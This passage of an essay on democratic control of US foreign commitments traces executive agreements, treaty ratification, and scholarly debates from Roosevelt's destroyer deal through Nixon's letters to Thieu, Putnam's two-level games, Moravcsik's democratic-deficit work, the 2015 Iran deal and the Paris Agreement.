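Roosevelt could also have asked Congress to approve the exchange afterwards. Casto points out that Jefferson did this after buying Louisiana, and Lincoln after his first measures in the Civil War. A president who admits to exceeding the law and asks for approval leaves the law intact for the next president, whereas a legal opinion that the law permitted the action can serve later presidents as a precedent. For this reason, some scholars consider open prerogative safer than broad legal claims. Verbois (2024), in *The problematic but seductive call of prerogative power*, argues against bringing Locke's prerogative into the American system in either form.

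Congress shared the responsibility. McNary wanted Britain to get the ships but did not want to vote for the transfer. When legislators avoid a vote, the president has room to act, but voters cannot hold them to account for the decision. Roosevelt handled the next step better by asking Congress for the Lend-Lease Act, which allowed him to supply Britain on a far larger scale. Both houses passed it in March 1941 after two months of public debate.

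### McDougal and Lans against Borchard

By 1945 the United States was planning to join the United Nations and new international financial institutions, and many people feared another Senate defeat like the one in 1920. In two articles in the *Yale Law Journal* that year, Myres McDougal and Asher Lans argued that the country could avoid this risk because a congressional-executive agreement, approved by a majority in both houses, could do anything a treaty could.

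Part of their case was legal. The Constitution bars states from making treaties but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents, so its drafters knew that not every international agreement was a treaty. Congress also has powers over trade, money and war. It had annexed Texas in 1845 and Hawaii in 1898 by joint resolution after treaties failed to get through the Senate, and since 1934 it had authorized presidents to negotiate lower tariffs.

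McDougal and Lans also argued that requiring a majority in both houses was closer to majority rule than the treaty rule, which let a third of the senators plus one defeat what most of the country wanted. At the 1940 census, the seventeen least populous states had about 8 percent of the population but elected 34 of the 96 senators, enough to block any treaty. The House, which represents people roughly in proportion to their numbers, had no vote on treaties.

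Edwin Borchard, their colleague at Yale, had already criticized Jackson's reasoning in *The Attorney General's Opinion on the Exchange of Destroyers for Naval Bases* (1940). In his reply to McDougal and Lans, he denied that the two forms were interchangeable. He argued that the founders had chosen the two-thirds rule deliberately, and that it would mean nothing if a president could avoid it whenever he lacked the votes. Earlier executive agreements had mostly covered routine business or carried out policies that Congress had already set, and Borchard did not think a long history of small agreements authorized large ones. He held that Americans could amend the Constitution if they disliked the two-thirds rule.

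McDougal and Lans had the better argument about which rule is more democratic, though a two-thirds requirement also has a democratic purpose. A treaty can bind the country for decades, and requiring wide agreement makes it less likely that a narrow majority will approve one that voters would soon reject. Borchard had the better argument about who should change the rule. In May 1945 the House voted 288 to 88 for an amendment to let majorities of both houses approve treaties, but the Senate did not act on it. Congress and presidents instead settled the matter by practice, mainly for trade and finance. That summer, Congress approved American membership in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank by ordinary statute.

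McDougal and Lans also defended agreements that the president makes alone, within the president's own constitutional powers. Their democratic argument does not apply to these agreements, because neither house votes on them. But "executive agreement" refers both to these and to agreements that Congress approves, so readers can easily mistake a defense of one kind for a defense of the other.

### The Bricker amendment fails by one vote

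Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed a constitutional amendment to limit both treaties and executive agreements, and by January 1953 nearly two-thirds of the Senate had joined him in sponsoring it. Some supporters objected to *Pink* and to the agreements Roosevelt made with Stalin at Yalta in 1945. Others feared that human rights treaties would override state laws, including segregation laws. President Dwight Eisenhower opposed the amendment because he thought it would cripple the conduct of foreign policy.

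The Senate voted down Bricker's text in February 1954. The next day it considered a milder version by Walter George, a Georgia Democrat, which would have required an act of Congress for an executive agreement to become law inside the United States. The vote was 60 to 31 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds needed. The House and three-quarters of the states would still have had to approve it.

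George's text would have reversed the main result of *Pink* and come close to Locke's rule that foreign promises cannot make domestic law. Presidents could still have made promises abroad. Meanwhile, courts addressed some of the fears behind the amendment. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because it conflicted with a procedure set by Congress. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that an executive agreement with Britain could not deprive a soldier's wife of a jury trial.

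### National commitments and the Case Act

In the 1960s senators worried more about promises that could lead to war than about changes to domestic law. Congress had passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution in 1964 after considering it for two days and relying on false information, and President Lyndon Johnson used it to justify fighting in Vietnam with half a million American troops. J. William Fulbright, who had guided the resolution through the Senate, came to regret it. In June 1969 he persuaded the Senate to adopt the National Commitments Resolution by 70 votes to 16.

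The resolution defined a national commitment as the use of American forces on foreign territory, or a promise to help another country with armed forces or money, immediately or if certain events occurred. It declared that such a commitment should require action by both the executive and Congress, through a treaty, a statute or a resolution of both houses made for that purpose. This was a good statement of what democratic authorization requires, and it avoided the question of whether a promise was legally binding. But it expressed only the Senate's opinion, and President Richard Nixon had no legal duty to follow it.

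A Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington then investigated what presidents had already promised. It found that in 1960 the United States had secretly agreed to support an Ethiopian army of 40,000 men, and that American and Thai officers had drawn up a secret plan for joint military action. It also found that in 1968 General Earle Wheeler had told Spanish officers that American troops based in Spain were a more credible guarantee than any written document. As with the French fleet in 1912, another country could rely on American actions as well as signed agreements.

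Senator Clifford Case, a New Jersey Republican, proposed a modest remedy, which the Senate passed by 81 votes to none. The Case Act of 1972 required the secretary of state to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after it took effect. If the president thought publication would harm national security, the text would go only to both houses' foreign affairs committees, which had to keep it secret.

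Under the Act, Congress learned of agreements only after they had bound the country, and it had no vote on them. Once members knew about an agreement, they could refuse to fund it, hold hearings or pass a law in response. However, the executive decided what counted as an "international agreement," and the Act did not cover promises that the executive considered non-binding. Congress did not require reports on any of those until it amended the law in 2022.

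### Nixon's letters to Thieu

Three months after the Case Act became law, Nixon made the kind of promise the National Commitments Resolution addressed. He was trying to persuade Nguyen Van Thieu, the president of South Vietnam, to accept a peace agreement that would leave more than 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers in the south. On November 14, 1972, Nixon assured Thieu in a letter that if North Vietnam broke the agreement, he intended to take "swift and severe retaliatory action." On January 5, 1973, he wrote that the United States would "respond with full force." Thieu accepted the agreement later that month. The administration did not send the letters to Congress.

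By Jackson's 1940 standard, Nixon's promise clearly needed the Senate's approval. Jackson had justified the destroyer deal on the grounds that it did not oblige Congress to do anything later, whereas Nixon was promising a future bombing campaign that Congress would have to fund.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later argued that the letters stated what the president intended to do and added little to Nixon's public warnings to North Vietnam. This is partly right, since anyone could have guessed in early 1973 that Nixon might bomb again. But a president is less free to change his mind after a written assurance to an ally than after a public threat to an enemy, because the assurance gives the ally a reason to rely on it. How far Thieu relied on the letters is less certain, because Nixon had also told him that the United States would sign the peace agreement without him if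 necessary and that American aid would then stop.

Congress prohibited spending on combat in Indochina after August 15, 1973, and Nixon signed the ban into law on July 1. Congress still did not know about the letters. Nixon resigned over the Watergate scandal in August 1974. The next day his successor, Gerald Ford, wrote to Thieu that existing American commitments remained valid. But the law now prevented Ford from keeping the most important one. When North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975, Ford asked Congress for $722 million in military aid for South Vietnam, and Congress did not provide it.

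Nguyen Tien Hung, one of Thieu's former ministers, released the letters in Washington on April 30, 1975, the day Saigon fell. Members of Congress could fairly say they had broken no promise of their own. If Nixon had shown them the letters in January 1973, they would probably have refused to support a return to war, and Thieu would have known before he accepted the agreement how little he could rely on the assurance.

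## 1985–2010: the democratic-deficit critique and its critics

From the 1980s, political scientists looked for lasting causes of commitments like Nixon's letters to Thieu, which were easy to blame on one secretive president. Some asked whether subjects such as nuclear strategy were too technical for voters and legislators to decide. Others suspected that governments make agreements with one another partly to escape opponents at home. Critics of the European Community, which became part of the new European Union (EU) in 1993, already called the result the democratic deficit, meaning that decisions made between governments escape the control citizens have over domestic ones.

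### Dahl's answer to rule by experts

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, had worried about nuclear weapons and democracy for decades. Arms Control Wonk (2016), a blog on nuclear policy, quotes a 1953 essay in which he wrote that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in this field. His book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) examined the obvious conclusion that experts should decide. He called this idea guardianship in *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl 1985), a lecture he adapted from the book and gave in Chile.

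Guardians would rule because they understand what is good for the public, know how to achieve it, and have the virtue to pursue it instead of their own interests. Plato gave the classic version of this argument, and Lenin made a similar claim for the Communist Party. Dahl thought nuclear weapons were the best modern case for guardianship, because few policies are as complicated and none could kill as many people.

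Dahl's main reply was that decisions about nuclear weapons are only partly technical. Suppose Soviet missiles have destroyed several American cities, and the president must decide whether to fire on Soviet cities in return. A physicist can estimate how many people would die, but whether it is right to kill them when doing so would save nobody is a moral question. Dahl saw no reason to think weapons specialists were better than anyone else at answering moral questions. America's Catholic bishops had condemned such retaliation in a 1983 letter. Dahl noted that their critics disputed much of the letter, but not the claim that these decisions require moral judgment.

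Dahl doubted that any training, moral or technical, would equip guardians to decide for the country, because some choices about risk have no expert answer. He compared a strategy that has a good chance of preventing nuclear war, but would kill nearly all Americans if it failed, with one that is more likely to fail but would then kill about a quarter of them. Dahl gave no exact odds, but if the first had a 10 percent chance of failing and the second a 40 percent chance, the expected loss would be about a tenth of the population either way. People who accept these figures could still disagree about whether to make war less likely or make it survivable for most Americans, and in practice nobody knows the odds.

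Dahl also described experts failing in their own field. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. After it did, arms control became harder, and by the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to single warheads. This example is weaker than Dahl's argument about risk because he did not show that Congress or the voters would have chosen better.

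Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, objects that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. This is hard to deny, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify those people or remove the ones who prove unfit, a practical difficulty that Dahl also raised.

An elected president is not a guardian in Dahl's sense, because voters give a president authority for a few years, whereas guardians would hold power permanently and the people could recover it only by revolution. Defenders of executive discretion can therefore accept Dahl's whole argument and still want the president to decide after hearing from the experts. Secret commitments are harder for them to defend, because voters cannot take back authority over a decision they do not know about. A president who hides a promise has something close to a guardian's power over it.

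### Dahl's doubts about international democracy

A nuclear war would also kill people in countries that had no part in starting it. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concludes that no single country can govern its nuclear weapons democratically, because many of the people those weapons could kill cannot vote there. One possible remedy is an international body that represents everyone.

In *Can international organizations be democratic?*, Dahl (1999) argued that an international organization "is not and probably cannot be a democracy." Citizens of democratic countries already find it very hard to control foreign policy at home, and he saw no reason to expect them to do better when they had to share control with the citizens of many other countries. A real public debate would require parties and candidates to compete for office internationally, as they do within a country. Dahl wanted countries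 to weigh the loss of democratic control against the benefits of international organizations, but he did not conclude that they should leave them.

If he was right, an international body cannot make up for control that citizens lose at home. The democratic authority behind a foreign commitment has to come from each country's own institutions, so the division of work between the executive and the legislature matters a great deal.

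### Putnam's two-level game

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described a leader as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with domestic legislators, officials and interest groups. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a country's "win-set." Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Approval, which Putnam called ratification, need not involve a formal vote. If a government promises its lenders an austerity program and the unions refuse to cooperate, ratification in this sense has failed.

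Suppose a country wants to pay its neighbor to close a polluting power plant. The neighbor will not do it for less than $50 million. The president would pay up to $100 million. Of the 100 legislators, 30 would pay up to $100 million, 25 up to $80 million, 15 up to $60 million, and 30 up to $40 million. The table shows which deals are possible under different rules, and what the country would pay if the negotiators settled halfway between the lowest and highest possible amounts.

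| Approval needed | Highest payment that would pass | Possible deals | Halfway payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; the president decides | $100 million | $50–100 million | $75 million |
| 51 votes | $80 million, with 55 votes | $50–80 million | $65 million |
| 67 votes | $60 million, with 70 votes | $50–60 million | $55 million |
| 80 votes | $40 million, with 100 votes | None | No deal |

The 67-vote rule saves the country $20 million compared with letting the president decide alone, because the president can truthfully say that the legislature will not pay more than $60 million. An 80-vote rule leaves the plant running, even though 70 members would have paid enough to close it.

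American negotiators used the first effect in talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that a new treaty had to be acceptable to 67 senators, and President Jimmy Carter wrote to Panama's leader that further concessions would threaten the treaty's chances. In 1978 each of the two canal treaties received 68 votes.

In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing certain imports that kept tariffs on them high, but Congress refused to go along. Putnam called this "involuntary defection" because the government broke its word for lack of domestic approval, not by choice. Ford was in much the same position in 1975, when he could not keep Nixon's promise to Thieu. Other governments learn from such cases to distrust American promises or to ask for more in return. Congress tried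 to reassure them in 1974 with a law that guaranteed trade agreements a yes-or-no vote without amendments, a procedure that became known as "fast track."

Putnam's account weakens a common argument for executive discretion, that a leader who can act alone bargains from a stronger position. Such a leader can make more deals but has less excuse for refusing bad terms. But the bargaining advantage of a ratification vote depends on the other side believing that the vote could fail. Negotiators have good reason to exaggerate the opposition at home, and Putnam found that governments usually understand one another's domestic politics poorly.

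Legislative approval can also be expensive. When President Barack Obama sought Republican votes for the New START arms treaty with Russia in 2010, he promised about $85 billion over ten years for the facilities that maintain American nuclear weapons. *The Ratification Premium* describes how dovish presidents can get past domestic constraints by striking deals with other politicians. Legislative consent obtained this way is real, but voters who supported the treaty because they wanted fewer nuclear weapons may not have wanted the spending that came with it.

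Sometimes a leader blocks an agreement that others at home and abroad would accept. Putnam cites evidence that about 80 percent of senators and of the American public would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 with certain reservations, and that Britain and France would have accepted the reservations too. President Wilson refused them.

### How agreements free executives at home

Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where officials from both West Germany and the United States used foreign pressure to win arguments at home. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, and the United States promised to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted as though the other governments had forced him into the stimulus. His closest advisers suspected that he had wanted it all along but could not easily have got it past his finance ministry, his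 coalition partners and the central bank. Some American negotiators invited foreign governments to put more pressure on Washington over oil.

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik (1994), in *Why the European Union Strengthens the State*, built a general theory from this possibility. Other writers on two-level games had stressed leaders who accept tighter constraints at home to bargain better abroad. Moravcsik argued that leaders care more about domestic politics than international politics and usually want looser constraints at home. He argued that international agreements help them control four things: initiative, institutions, information and ideas.

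Suppose a finance minister wants high interest rates to bring down inflation, and much of her own party disagrees. If she negotiates an exchange-rate agreement with other finance ministers, she has the initiative, because only governments can make proposals. Parliament must then accept or reject the finished package whole, or it gets no vote because the agreement takes a form that does not need one. She knows what the other governments were willing to concede, but her opponents do not, so they cannot easily dispute her claim that no better terms were available. She can also defend high interest rates as part of building Europe, which may be more popular than defending them as a cure for inflation.

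Putnam gives an example of how much the choice of package can matter. Suppose 45 percent of the members of parliament want agreement A but would rather have no agreement than B. Another 45 percent want B but would rather have no agreement than A. The last 10 percent like B best but prefer A to no agreement. B would beat A in a vote by 55 to 45. A minister who prefers A can avoid that vote by negotiating A and asking parliament to accept or reject it. Parliament accepts it, also by 55 to 45. Members have consented to A without having had the chance to choose B, which most of them preferred.

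Moravcsik also found a minister describing the strategy in writing. In 1981 Nigel Lawson, then at the British Treasury, wrote to Chancellor Geoffrey Howe about joining the European Monetary System, which limited exchange-rate movements. Lawson expected some colleagues to demand a looser monetary policy as the next election approached. Those colleagues were also the keenest on joining the system, which would make a looser policy harder, so by joining, he wrote, "we turn their sword against them." Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher repeatedly refused, saying that membership would restrict her freedom of maneuver. The letter and her refusals are good evidence that ministers sometimes think as Lawson did and that leaders sometimes see an agreement as a constraint. Moravcsik's explanation is that appealing to Europe was worth much less in Britain than in Italy or France, where European integration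 was popular.

Wolf (1999), in *The New Raison d'État as a Problem for Democracy in World Society*, argued that governments accept commitments to one another partly to gain independence from their own societies. (*Raison d'état*, or reason of state, is the old doctrine that rulers may put the interests of the state above ordinary law and morality.) Wolf therefore saw the loss of democratic control as partly deliberate, whereas many people regard it as an unfortunate side effect of solving problems that cross borders.

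Motives like these are hard to prove, because a government that signs a pollution treaty only to get cleaner air still gains control of the agenda and the information. The power that agreements add is also hard to measure, because ministers in most European parliaments already controlled the timetable and most of the expertise. The theory may fit the United States better than the countries it was written about, since a president who faces an independent Congress has more to gain by going around it.

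Moravcsik called the democratic deficit "a dilemma" and did not conclude that governments should end it. When ministers negotiated in private, they could cut tariffs and subsidies that steelmakers or farmers would have fought in parliament to keep. Opening up the process might make the European Community more legitimate in the short term but worse at serving most Europeans.

### Indirect accountability and realistic standards

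A decade later, Moravcsik (2004) argued in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?* that the EU did not have much of a democratic deficit. He complained that critics compared international organizations with an ideal democracy that does not exist anywhere. Real democracies let judges, central bankers and regulators make many decisions without a vote, because most citizens have no time to study most issues, majorities can mistreat minorities, and well-organized lobbies exploit everyone else's inattention. He proposed judging international organizations by the ordinary practice of established democracies.

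The EU did well by that standard. Elected governments sent the ministers and diplomats who approved its laws, and could recall or re-instruct them at will. Ordinary legislation needed the support of 70 to 100 percent of the governments' weighted votes, a higher threshold than any national legislature uses. The EU had no army or police force, and its revenue was capped at about 1.3 percent of GDP. Its officials had most independence in fields such as central banking and constitutional law, where national governments also keep politicians at a distance. (He conceded that the European Central Bank was more independent than any national one.)

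This defense relies on indirect accountability. Voters choose a government, the government instructs a minister, and the minister votes in Brussels. Scharpf (1995) had already pointed out two weaknesses in this argument. Responsibility is spread among so many governments that voters cannot tell whom to blame, and the argument directly supports only unanimous decisions. If other governments outvote Denmark's, Danish voters cannot punish the ministers responsible.

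A private agreement between two leaders avoids both of Scharpf's problems, since each leader has consented and there are only two people to blame. But it lacks nearly everything else that Moravcsik relied on, such as the large majorities, the European Parliament's power to amend laws, and the thousands of officials who make it hard to keep a secret. His defense of the EU therefore lends little support to leaders who make promises alone. He was skeptical about extending his conclusion to other organizations, because it depended on national governments being influential, democratic and technically competent.

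The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed another standard in 2006, for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). They thought global democracy was out of reach for now. They also thought the consent of governments was not enough, because many governments are undemocratic and international officials gain discretion after states have joined. In their view, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must not persist in serious human rights violations, it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and it must act in line with its own rules and declared goals. It must also release enough information for outsiders, such as journalists and campaign groups, to check its claims and dispute its aims.

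Buchanan and Keohane were writing about permanent institutions, and their standard does not specify who should consent for a democratic state, so a president could do it without asking anyone. Their requirement about information is easier to apply to a single commitment, because an outsider can ask what the parties promised and whether they are doing it. A government that publishes nothing fails this requirement even if the agreement is good.

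### Whether international agreements can improve democracy

In 2009 Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Moravcsik went further and argued that international organizations can make their members more democratic. They meant constitutional democracy, in which majorities rule but the constitution also protects minorities, keeps powerful factions in check and encourages informed debate. They accepted that these organizations can reduce participation, and held that the overall effect varies by case.

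To illustrate the argument about factions, suppose a steel tariff earns steel companies $200 million a year and costs each of 100 million households $5. The country loses $300 million overall, but the companies will spend heavily to keep the tariff, while hardly any households will write to a legislator about $5. A trade agreement gives the government a reason to refuse the companies, and gives exporters who would suffer from retaliation a reason to support the government.

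A good example involving rights is the European Court of Human Rights' 1981 ruling that Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The British government changed the law the next year. A local majority might have kept the ban much longer.

Erik Gartzke and Megumi Naoi replied in 2011 that the rule of law, insulated officials and protection for minorities are valuable but do not make a government democratic, and that other kinds of government can have them too. An agreement may therefore improve a country's policies without making the country more democratic. They added that anyone who defends such agreements as democratic must still show that the benefits outweigh the loss of representation.

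Keohane and his colleagues' answer works well for some rights. A majority cannot rule for long without free speech and fair elections, so a treaty that protects these rights also protects democracy. Their answer works less well for trade. Cheaper steel may be good for most people, but a country with steel tariffs can be fully democratic, and its voters may want to keep the steel towns going even at a cost.

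International negotiation also does not reliably defeat lobbies or protect rights. American drug, software and entertainment companies pressed hard for the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, which required other countries to give patents and copyrights stronger protection. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a committee of the United Nations Security Council added many names to a list of suspected supporters of terrorism whose assets every country had to freeze. People on the list had no hearing. The governments on the committee had agreed among themselves to impose a penalty that many of them could not have imposed at home without a court. Judicial review eventually protected one person on the list, the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down the European measure that froze his assets, because he had not been able to answer the evidence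 against him.

### Elections and public opinion as restraints

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, thought both sides of this debate expected too much of legislatures and courts. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argued that Madison's plan for the branches of government to check one another no longer works, because Congress hands the president broad powers in advance and reacts late in a crisis, as it did after September 11 and in the financial crisis of 2008, and judges usually defer. They were writing mainly about presidents at home, but their argument also covers foreign affairs.

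Posner and Vermeule argue that political restraints on presidents matter more than legal ones. Presidents want reelection, their parties want to keep power, and an unpopular president can get little done. Presidents also need people to believe them, so they sometimes limit their own freedom, for example by appointing members of the other party, explaining their decisions in public, or acting together with other countries.

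Roosevelt's destroyer deal fits this account quite well, because the coming election gave him a reason to sound out his opponent first. Nixon's letters to Thieu fit it badly, because he wrote them after winning his last election and kept them from the voters. Elections only weakly restrain a leader who cannot run again, and neither elections nor public opinion can do much about a promise that stays secret.

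Even when a promise is public, an election is a clumsy way to object to it, as Moravcsik argued in 1994. A voter who dislikes one agreement but supports the government on taxes and schools will probably still vote to re-elect it, and by election day people may have adjusted to the agreement.

Posner and Vermeule could reply that legal limits fail for similar reasons. Congress did not manage to ban combat in Indochina until 1973, when the war was unpopular and the Watergate scandal had weakened Nixon. That is true, but public opinion alone had not stopped the bombing, and Congress still needed a statute to do so. A statute that makes the executive disclose its agreements also gives voters and journalists something to react to. So if public opinion is the main restraint on presidents, even people who think Congress is too slow to approve agreements have a reason to support stricter disclosure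 rules.

### What evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could find out whether countries with demanding ratification rules get better terms, whether ministers use agreements to defeat opponents at home, whether lobbies do better in parliaments or in international talks, and how often voters punish a leader for a foreign commitment. These questions are hard to answer, partly because leaders choose the form of their agreements. If agreements approved by the Senate last longer than those a president makes alone, the Senate's approval may be the reason, or presidents may send the Senate only the agreements they already expect to last. The best evidence about motives is in private papers such as Lawson's letter, which usually become public decades later.

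Evidence could not settle other disagreements. If researchers proved that agreements made by executives alone serve most citizens better than those that legislatures approve, a person who values democracy for its results would have reason to let executives act alone. Dahl would still have objected, because he considered helping to make the laws one lives under a basic freedom. He also thought that a people allowed to make its own mistakes can learn from them, whereas rule by guardians would stunt its moral judgment. Gartzke and Naoi's dispute with Keohane and his colleagues is partly of this kind, since they disagree about whether protecting minorities is part of democracy or a separate good.

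Moravcsik proposed judging international bodies by what established democracies already do. This combines a factual question, whether the EU resembles its member states, with a normative one, whether those states' practice is good enough. He allowed that people might want to criticize the general drift toward strong executives. His standard is particularly unhelpful for judging commitments that executives make alone. Nearly every established democracy permits them, so they pass automatically.

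## 2008–2026: non-binding deals and congressional oversight in the United States

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for his part in the 1993 murders of two teenage girls. A treaty approved by the Senate required the police to tell him after his arrest that he could contact the Mexican consulate, but they did not. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to reconsider his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. Texas refused, because under its rules Medellín had raised the treaty violation too late.

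In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. Nobody disputed that the United States had a duty under international law to obey the Hague ruling. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the treaties behind the ruling did not make it enforceable in American courts, and that only Congress could change that. Bush's lawyers relied on *Pink* and similar cases, in which a president's agreement had overridden state law. Roberts answered that those cases concerned a "narrow and strictly limited" power to settle international claims, which Congress had long accepted. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of that duty.

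The decision left presidents free to make promises to other governments but limited the effect of those promises in domestic law, much as Locke had when he wrote that only the legislature makes law. A president who wants to avoid Congress therefore has to promise something that needs no new law, or find an existing statute that allows it. Barack Obama relied on existing statutes for both of his best-known agreements.

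### Why presidents choose promises that do not bind

Most legal scholars think a president can make a binding agreement alone only on a few subjects, such as recognizing governments and settling claims, but the executive maintains that it can make non-binding ones on practically anything. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), trace this power to the president's control of diplomacy. If a president may tell another government what the United States intends to do, it is hard to see why writing it down should need a vote. That reasoning works well for actions already within the president's power, but less well for promises that Congress will have to pay for.

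Presidents have also had less success with treaties. Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Obama about five. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the Iran deal was not a treaty, he replied, "you can't pass a treaty anymore." The average number of binding executive agreements also fell, from 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

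Officials whom Bradley and colleagues interviewed gave more ordinary reasons for using non-binding agreements. An Environmental Protection Agency official preferred them because Congress might cut the agency's funding. At the Federal Trade Commission, legal review could consist of an email from the State Department suggesting "intend to" instead of "shall." Other governments often ask for non-binding agreements because their own rules for binding ones are slow. In Colombia, for example, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission official said that an agency needs approval from the highest level of government to sign a binding agreement. So an American agency may choose a non-binding agreement to avoid its partner's procedures rather than its own.

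### The 2015 Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to enrich uranium only to a low level, give up most of its stockpile, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and admit inspectors. In return, the other governments would lift sanctions. Nobody signed the document, and the State Department called it a political commitment, but Iran insisted that it was binding.

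Obama could carry out the American side of the deal without a new law because the sanctions statutes let the president waive sanctions in the national interest. Congress had allowed those waivers to give presidents room to negotiate, but it had not voted on this deal, and many members thought such an important agreement needed their approval.

In March 2015, forty-seven Republican senators signed an open letter, drafted by Tom Cotton of Arkansas, telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke a deal Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen." Iran's foreign minister answered that revoking the deal would violate international law. Critics accused the senators of sabotaging a negotiation that was the president's to conduct, and sabotage was probably their aim. The letter also gave Iran accurate information about what it was being offered, which South Vietnam's President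 Thieu had lacked in 1973.

Congress then passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act to give itself a role in reviewing any nuclear deal with Iran. The vote was 98 to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House, and Obama signed the act in May 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains that the president must send Congress the text and all related materials within five days of reaching any agreement related to Iran's nuclear program, binding or not. The secretary of state must assess whether Iran's compliance can be verified, and the president must certify that the agreement meets American goals on nuclear weapons. Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement, or 60 if it is sent in midsummer, as the 2015 deal was. During the review, the president may not ease sanctions imposed by statute.

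Congress can approve the agreement, disapprove it or do nothing. If it does nothing, the president can go ahead. Disapproval would stop the president from lifting sanctions but would not cancel the agreement. If the president vetoes the disapproval, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto.

If every senator is present, 34 can defeat a treaty, but under the review act 34 could save the Iran deal by sustaining a veto, and 41 could prevent a vote on disapproval. On September 10, 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a disapproval resolution and 42 voted against, which blocked the resolution. The next day the House rejected a resolution of approval by 269 votes to 162, but the deal went into effect despite majority opposition in both houses.

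Congress's vote for the review act is better evidence that it accepted the procedure than that it accepted the deal. To argue that Congress consented to the deal, defenders can point out that nearly every member voted for the act and that earlier Congresses had given presidents the power to waive sanctions. But Obama could have waived them without the act, so opponents of the deal had good reason to vote for a weak check when the alternative was none. The act resembles Ponsonby's rule of 1924, under which the absence of disapproval counted as approval.

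Members of Congress got the text, two months to review it and a public debate, more than the House of Commons got in 1914. But the United Nations Security Council endorsed the agreement on July 20, the day after Congress received it. By September, members who wanted to reject it had to consider that other countries would probably drop their sanctions whatever Congress did.

On May 8, 2018, President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and would restore sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Congress did not vote on leaving. The senators had correctly said in their letter that a new president could easily do this. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019.

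### Joining and leaving the Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change combines binding and non-binding promises. Each country is legally required to submit a plan for its emissions and report on its progress, but not to reach the target in its plan. The clause on cuts by rich countries says "should" instead of the binding "shall." Obama could therefore join in September 2016 without asking the Senate. He promised to cut emissions to at least 26 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, relying on regulations made under older statutes.

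Withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement took longer than leaving the Iran deal because the Paris agreement has a binding exit procedure. A country could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017 and gave notice on the first permitted day. The withdrawal took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again 30 days later, in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect on January 27, 2026.

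The Paris Agreement's binding exit procedure kept the United States a member for more than three years after Trump announced its withdrawal in 2017. But he also said the country would stop carrying out its emissions target at once, and nothing in the agreement prevented that. Whether the United States pursued its target therefore depended on who was president.

### Is a promise more democratic if it is easy to break?

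There is a democratic case for promises that the next president can drop. Voters should be able to change their minds, and a majority in 2016 has no obvious right to decide climate policy for voters in 2036. Locke's worry about standing rules for unpredictable foreigners supports this too. Trump and Biden both campaigned on reversing their predecessors' decisions about Paris, so the reversals followed elections in which voters could have known what was coming. (In 2016 Trump won the presidency with fewer votes than his opponent, which weakens the argument for the first one.)

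But voters may also want to make a lasting choice. A majority that supports a twenty-year climate policy cannot get one if other countries expect it to end after four years. Suppose another government must spend $10 billion now to close its coal plants, and an American president promises it $3 billion a year for five years. The government receives $15 billion if the promise lasts, but only $6 billion if the next president cancels it after two years. If the chance of cancellation is 60 percent, the expected payment is $9.6 billion, which is less than the government must spend. It should therefore refuse a bargain that would have benefited both countries if the promise had lasted.

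Ending an agreement also does not restore what each side knew or believed before it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up its stockpile and removed its centrifuges. When it then lost the benefits it was promised, it had new reasons to distrust an American offer.

The freedom to leave an agreement does not make up for a lack of consent at the start. A president who leaves without a vote also decides alone, and may be undoing something that most voters support. The ability to reverse a decision gives citizens some control afterwards, but only if they know about the decision and the harm can still be undone.

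Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compares the durability of treaties and executive agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. It uses survival analysis, a statistical method that can include agreements still in force when the data ended. Treaties lasted significantly longer, even after Nyarko accounted for other characteristics of the agreements.

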